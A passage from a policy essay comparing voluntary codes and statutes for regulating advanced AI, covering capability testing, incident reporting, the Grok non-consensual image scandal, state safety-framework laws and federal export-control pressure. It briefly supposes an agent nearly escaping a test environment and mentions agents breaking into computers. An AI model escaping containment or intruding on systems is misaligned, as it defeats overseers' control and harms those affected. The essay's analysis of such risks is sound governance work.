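0.3 × €100 million + 0.7 × €10 million = €37 million

If those precautions persuade legislators to relax and the chance falls to 0.2, the ceiling is €28 million:

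0.2 × €100 million + 0.8 × €10 million = €28 million

That figure includes the €10 million Norwick was spending anyway, and is less than the €30 million Norwick would have accepted if it had done nothing. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that early voluntary action makes society worse off when the regulator then negotiates an agreement, but better off when the regulator's only option is a law. This result depends on their assumptions, and disappears if the regulator's effort affects how strict the law is instead of how likely it is. Still, a government that praises companies for their safety policies and then shelves its bill may be giving up its bargaining power.

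The basic model also assumes that companies keep their agreements. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) drops that assumption, because almost no environmental agreements were legally binding. A company can sign, do nothing and face a law some years later. If Norwick counts a future cost at 80 percent of the same cost today, the threatened €30 million counts as €24 million. It would sign a code costing €28 million and then break it. Codes with frequent checks and quick consequences give companies less opportunity to do this.

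Glachant's model adds lobbying. A legislature that companies can easily influence will pass a weak law, so the threat of legislation behind a code is weak as well. Evidence that lobbyists softened a code therefore does not prove that a statute would have been stronger. In the model, whether a code or a statute works better depends on how easily lobbyists sway the legislature and how much the company cares about future costs.

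Both models treat a statute simply as a cost and leave out the fact that some AI companies are asking for statutes. In a race between companies, a statute also binds a company's rivals, so a careful company may prefer an expensive law for everyone to a cheaper code that its competitors can ignore.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

There is a strong case for putting testing methods in a code rather than a statute. The methods for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon or break into a network change every few months. If a parliament wrote a particular test into law, the test would probably be useless by the next election. Companies also know these methods best, and they build very different systems.

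The other questions point towards a statute. The possible harm is extreme, a company loses time and money by finding a danger, and outsiders have no results to examine if the company never runs a test. The duty to test, outside evaluators' right of access and the regulator's power to see the results therefore belong in a statute, where they will still apply when particular tests go out of date.

It is harder to say whether a code or a statute should set the acceptable level of risk. Companies have no special authority to decide it, but few legislators could choose a sensible limit on how often a model may succeed in attacking a simulated network. A statute could instead require a public body to set a minimum standard for each severe risk, publish its reasons and review the standard every year.

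### Reporting serious incidents

Almost every consideration favours using a statute to require companies to report serious incidents. The basic duty to tell an authority that something has gone badly wrong hardly changes as models improve. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet, since a report may bring bad publicity, lawsuits and awkward questions, and outsiders often cannot tell when a company has failed to report.

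The EU AI Act defines a serious incident so vaguely that it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. A code of practice can explain an existing legal duty but cannot reliably extend it.

American states put more of this in the law itself. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours. A code would still be useful for the reporting form, worked examples of borderline cases and advice on preserving evidence.

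A code that encourages companies to share near misses confidentially could work well alongside a legal duty to report actual harm. If Norwick's staff stop an agent just before it escapes a test environment, a report could help other companies avoid the same mistake, but a heavy penalty for the underlying error would discourage Norwick from looking for near misses.

### Sexual images made without consent

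In the first days of January 2026, many people on the social network X were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs. They posted a picture, or replied to someone else's, and asked Grok to show the person in a bikini or less. Some of the pictures were of children. Grok published the results on X, where the victim and everyone else could see them.

X first restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for the abuse instead of stopping it. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, and two days later X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

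xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European code the previous summer. That did not help much, because the four risks that every signatory must assess do not include sexual images. The code on marking AI-generated content would not have solved the problem either. A fake nude with a label on it still humiliates the person it shows.

On the six questions, using AI to undress people in pictures without their consent is about as clear a case for a statute as generative AI offers. The harm is severe, and a victim cannot take back a picture that strangers have saved. The rule will not become outdated, because better image models will not make the practice acceptable. A company may also profit from the feature. Officials can test for it by asking a chatbot to make such a picture from a consenting adult's photograph. A legislature is also a proper body to decide that a person's control over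 their own image outweighs a user's freedom to create.

In an earlier British case, Ofcom praised the Internet Watch Foundation, an industry body that gets abusive images of children taken down, as effective self-regulation. Internet providers had nothing to gain from hosting them and a lot to lose. For nudify apps, abusive images are the product, so the companies would lack the shared interest that an industry code relies on.

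The EU has since added the practice to the AI Act's list of prohibited uses. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, apply to prohibited practices. The ban takes effect eleven months after the Grok scandal, which is quick for European legislation, partly because legislators were already negotiating amendments to the Act and could add the ban to them.

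Even here, a code has some use. The ban is simple to apply to an app made to produce fake nude images of real people. It is harder to apply to a general image generator, because no filter stops every prohibited request and somebody has to decide how good the safeguards must be. A code could describe current methods of recognising real people, blocking prompts altered to evade filters and dealing with complaints, while the statute would still define what is forbidden.

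The Grok case also offers Braithwaite some support, because X changed its product before any regulator had fined it. But X was under pressure from authorities with legal powers, as governments were blocking the service and opening investigations.

### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California and New York have combined a statute with rules that companies write themselves. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and after amendments it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

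This is the stronger kind of management-based regulation, because it covers both planning and carrying out the plan. It improves on a purely voluntary code because a company cannot opt out, and breaking a promise in its own framework becomes a breach of the law. But it also gives a company a reason to promise less. Norwick could once announce an ambitious safeguard for the publicity and quietly drop it later. With a penalty for falling short, its lawyers will ask for the framework to say that Norwick "may" adopt a safeguard, rather than that it "will".

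The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A delayed launch could cost a leading developer much more, so by Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning the fine alone will not make the developer follow an inconvenient plan. Bad publicity from a state attorney general's lawsuit may deter developers more.

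A minimum standard would help with the weaker promises, and the European code comes closer to setting one than either state's statute does. A state could keep its short statute and let an expert body write a code that defines an adequate framework. That body could then revise the code without returning to the legislature.

### A voluntary framework with export controls behind it

In 2026 the federal government took almost the opposite approach, combining a voluntary scheme with strong powers of coercion. An executive order in June called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial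 release of GPT-5.6 after the government asked it to.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need permission in practice. The threat model leads to much the same conclusion. If a company believes that refusing a request will probably cost it several weeks of sales of its best models, it will accept almost any request that costs less, even if compliance is formally voluntary.

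The arrangement had some advantages. It was fast, it gave officials access to models before release, and the threat behind it was clearly strong. If the government had waited for Congress, it might have had no access at all.

But a threat works best when companies know what will trigger it. Braithwaite's regulator is "contingently tough and forgiving", so a company can avoid the penalty by behaving well. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November. Without published criteria, companies don't know which result would lead to a withdrawal, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat rivals alike. Companies may try to please officials instead of making models safer.

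The scheme also has weak democratic authority. Congress passed export-control law to govern what leaves the country, but it has not voted on whether officials should approve AI models before Americans can use them. A statute could provide the same access with published criteria, a deadline for the government's decision and a right of appeal.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan for such legislation in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company with a much stronger new model would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one, though Amodei does not want a general pause.

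A voluntary code could include the first three measures, and several companies already do some of them. The fourth requires a statute, because only a law can let a government stop an unwilling company. Companies could agree to a waiting period, but each would be tempted to break it, and an agreement among competitors to slow down might also bring an antitrust case. Chatbot subscribers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI and others in September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

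David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In a definition ACMA quotes, regulatory capture occurs when an industry repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic already has evaluators on its premises, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Large companies can also afford compliance departments that a new competitor cannot.

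The details do not fit the charge very well. The plan targets frontier developers, so it would spare most start-ups. A waiting period would constrain whoever had the strongest model, so a company trying to entrench its lead would be unlikely to begin by asking for one. The power to block training could hurt Anthropic as much as anyone. The charge would be stronger if the final text set expensive requirements for companies well behind the frontier, or let the leading developers choose the evaluators.

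The risk of capture is also a poor reason to prefer codes to statutes. ACMA lists capture among the drawbacks of self-regulation and co-regulation, where companies are most closely involved in the drafting. A legislature at least votes in public. The concern that Anthropic would write the law applies more strongly to a code that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped to write and could refuse to sign.

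### Codes first, statutes first, or both together

The best argument for starting with a code is that nobody knows which precautions work when a technology is new, so a detailed statute would fix early guesses in place. A law written in early 2023 would have been about chatbots that answered questions, and might have done little about agents that break into other companies' computers. A code lets a government try out rules, drop the bad ones and learn enough to write a better law. Australia had enforceable rules on AI-generated abuse material years before its new statute was due to begin.

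This argument holds only for a limited time. A code meant to be temporary can make the bill that was due to follow it seem less urgent, as Fleckinger and Glachant's model suggests and as may have happened in Canada. A government that starts with a code should therefore announce when it will review the code, what evidence would count as failure and what it will do if the code fails. The threat to act is more believable if the legislature has already granted the power to do so, as it had in the EU.

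The best case for starting with a statute is that some rules don't need to be tried out in a code first. Legislators knew enough to ban fake nudes of real people before anyone had written a code about them. They also know that regulators need access to records, that companies should not punish whistleblowers, and that companies should report serious accidents to the authorities. Waiting to legislate on these matters would teach legislators nothing useful, and people would be harmed in the meantime. A statute also binds companies that would never sign a code, and for severe risks those companies may matter most.

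Statutes can also fail if a legislature acts before it understands the problem. The law may be so vague that no company can be sure it is complying, or so specific that companies follow it to the letter while the danger shifts to practices it doesn't cover. A bad law can take longer to repeal than it took to pass.

For most of the risks from advanced models, a statute and a code together are better than either alone, provided that each does a different job. The statute should contain the duties, the regulator's powers, the penalties and the few outright bans. The code should contain the methods and a deadline for revising them. Segerson and Wu (2006) point out that in the earlier model the regulator negotiates over how much a company will do, whereas some programmes set a public target first and then seek companies' help in meeting it. The second arrangement suits AI better, because the acceptable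 level of safety would already be set and companies would bargain only over how to reach it.

Combining a code with a statute takes more work to administer. Officials have to keep the two documents consistent, and companies will argue that any demanding measure in the code exceeds the statute, as Meta did in Europe. Legislators can reduce such disputes by stating clearly which decisions they are leaving to the code. They did not do this for acceptable risk in the AI Act, so the AI Office will have to settle that question one company at a time.
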